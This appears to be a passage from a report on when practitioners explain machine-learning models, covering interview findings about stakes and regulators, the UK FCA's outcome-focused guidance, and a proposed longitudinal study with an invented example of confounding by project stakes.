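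People who were comfortable without explanations tended to argue that little could go wrong. An interviewee at a shopping start-up did not mind a black box unless it caused harm. An executive at a health start-up thought explanations were unnecessary because the product only supported a human who made the diagnosis. The executive also called errors low-risk, since a patient might have a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth reply that the patient might disagree, and that people tend to defer to a model's predictions even when they would do better without them. If companies judge the stakes of their own products, they may leave out explanations that their customers would want.

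Regulators' attention also matters. Evite and colleagues interviewed an AI vendor in a weakly regulated market, who said that regulators there rarely asked how a model works. By contrast, the interviewee who certifies AI systems sorts them into four levels of autonomy and asks for more rigorous explanations where the risk is higher. A customer might be told only that a balance is too low, while an auditor tracing the decision through the system gets a more technical explanation.

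Some people avoided having to explain a model by not using one for the decision. An executive at a property start-up was happy to automate quality checks but thought that people should always do the valuations. Some of the experts in Fresz and colleagues' study considered AI inappropriate for any high-risk use.

### Complexity or consequences in UK guidance

If regulators expected fuller explanations of more complex models, firms would have a reason to change explanation methods as their models grew. If the requirements depended instead on the consequences for customers, they would be the same for a short decision tree and a neural network when firms used either to refuse loans.

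*AI Regulation in Financial Services*, by the law firm BCLP, describes the approach of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI testing programmes. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance focuses on duties to consumers, including vulnerable ones, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. None of these areas is defined by a model's type or size.

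Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, also stresses consequences in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. Bradley reads the examples as showing that controls matter most where AI informs decisions that significantly affect customers' finances. But Bradley doesn't mention explanations, which are only one of many kinds of control. These descriptions therefore don't establish whether the FCA expects a bank to explain 500 boosted trees more fully than a four-row tree that makes the same decisions.

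### A study that could settle the question

None of the surveys and interview studies described so far breaks down practitioners' choice of tool by data size or model type. Reviews of published papers compare work on tabular data with work on images, but the papers come from different researchers using different models. Experiments such as Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues' comparison of six tools do not involve practitioners.

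A better study would follow the same practitioners through many projects and log each project as it happens. Researchers would separately record the data type, the number of features and their correlations, the class of model, and the stakes. They would also record who the explanation was for, whether the team could see inside the model, and what the law required. Software could log which algorithm ran, so that a move from TreeSHAP to KernelSHAP would count as a change. Practitioners would briefly give reasons for their choices, including when they did not explain the model.

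Recording a project's stakes separately matters because they could create a false link between model complexity and the use of explanation tools. In an invented example, practitioners use an explanation tool in 80% of high-stakes projects and 20% of low-stakes ones, whatever the model.

| | Simple models | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes projects with an explanation | 60 of 75 | 20 of 25 |
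| Low-stakes projects with an explanation | 5 of 25 | 15 of 75 |
| **All projects with an explanation** | **65 of 100** | **35 of 100** |

Practitioners explain complex models less often because they happen to use them mostly for low-stakes work, such as recommending shirts. Complexity itself makes no difference here, but a survey that recorded only the type of model would make it look like the cause.

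Following the same people also removes differences between practitioners, such as training and taste. But people sometimes change tools for no particular reason, so the researchers would need a comparison group. Suppose 100 practitioners move to a more complex model while the data and stakes stay similar, and 20 of them change their explanation method. Another 100 start a new project with a similar model, and eight of them change. Chance would be unlikely to explain this gap of 12 percentage points, but it could plausibly explain the same gap if each group had only 25 people.

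Logged projects would still leave some doubt about cause, because practitioners choose their models partly by how easy they are to explain. A team that knows it will have to justify every refusal may never try a neural network. The researchers could add a short experiment that randomly assigns practitioners a model to explain. Half would get a version with 20 columns and half a version with 300, with the same instructions and the same invented customer. A second experiment could keep the columns fixed and vary the model, which would separate data complexity from model complexity. The tasks would lack the deadlines and auditors of a real bank, so the researchers would need to check whether people made similar choices in their logged projects.
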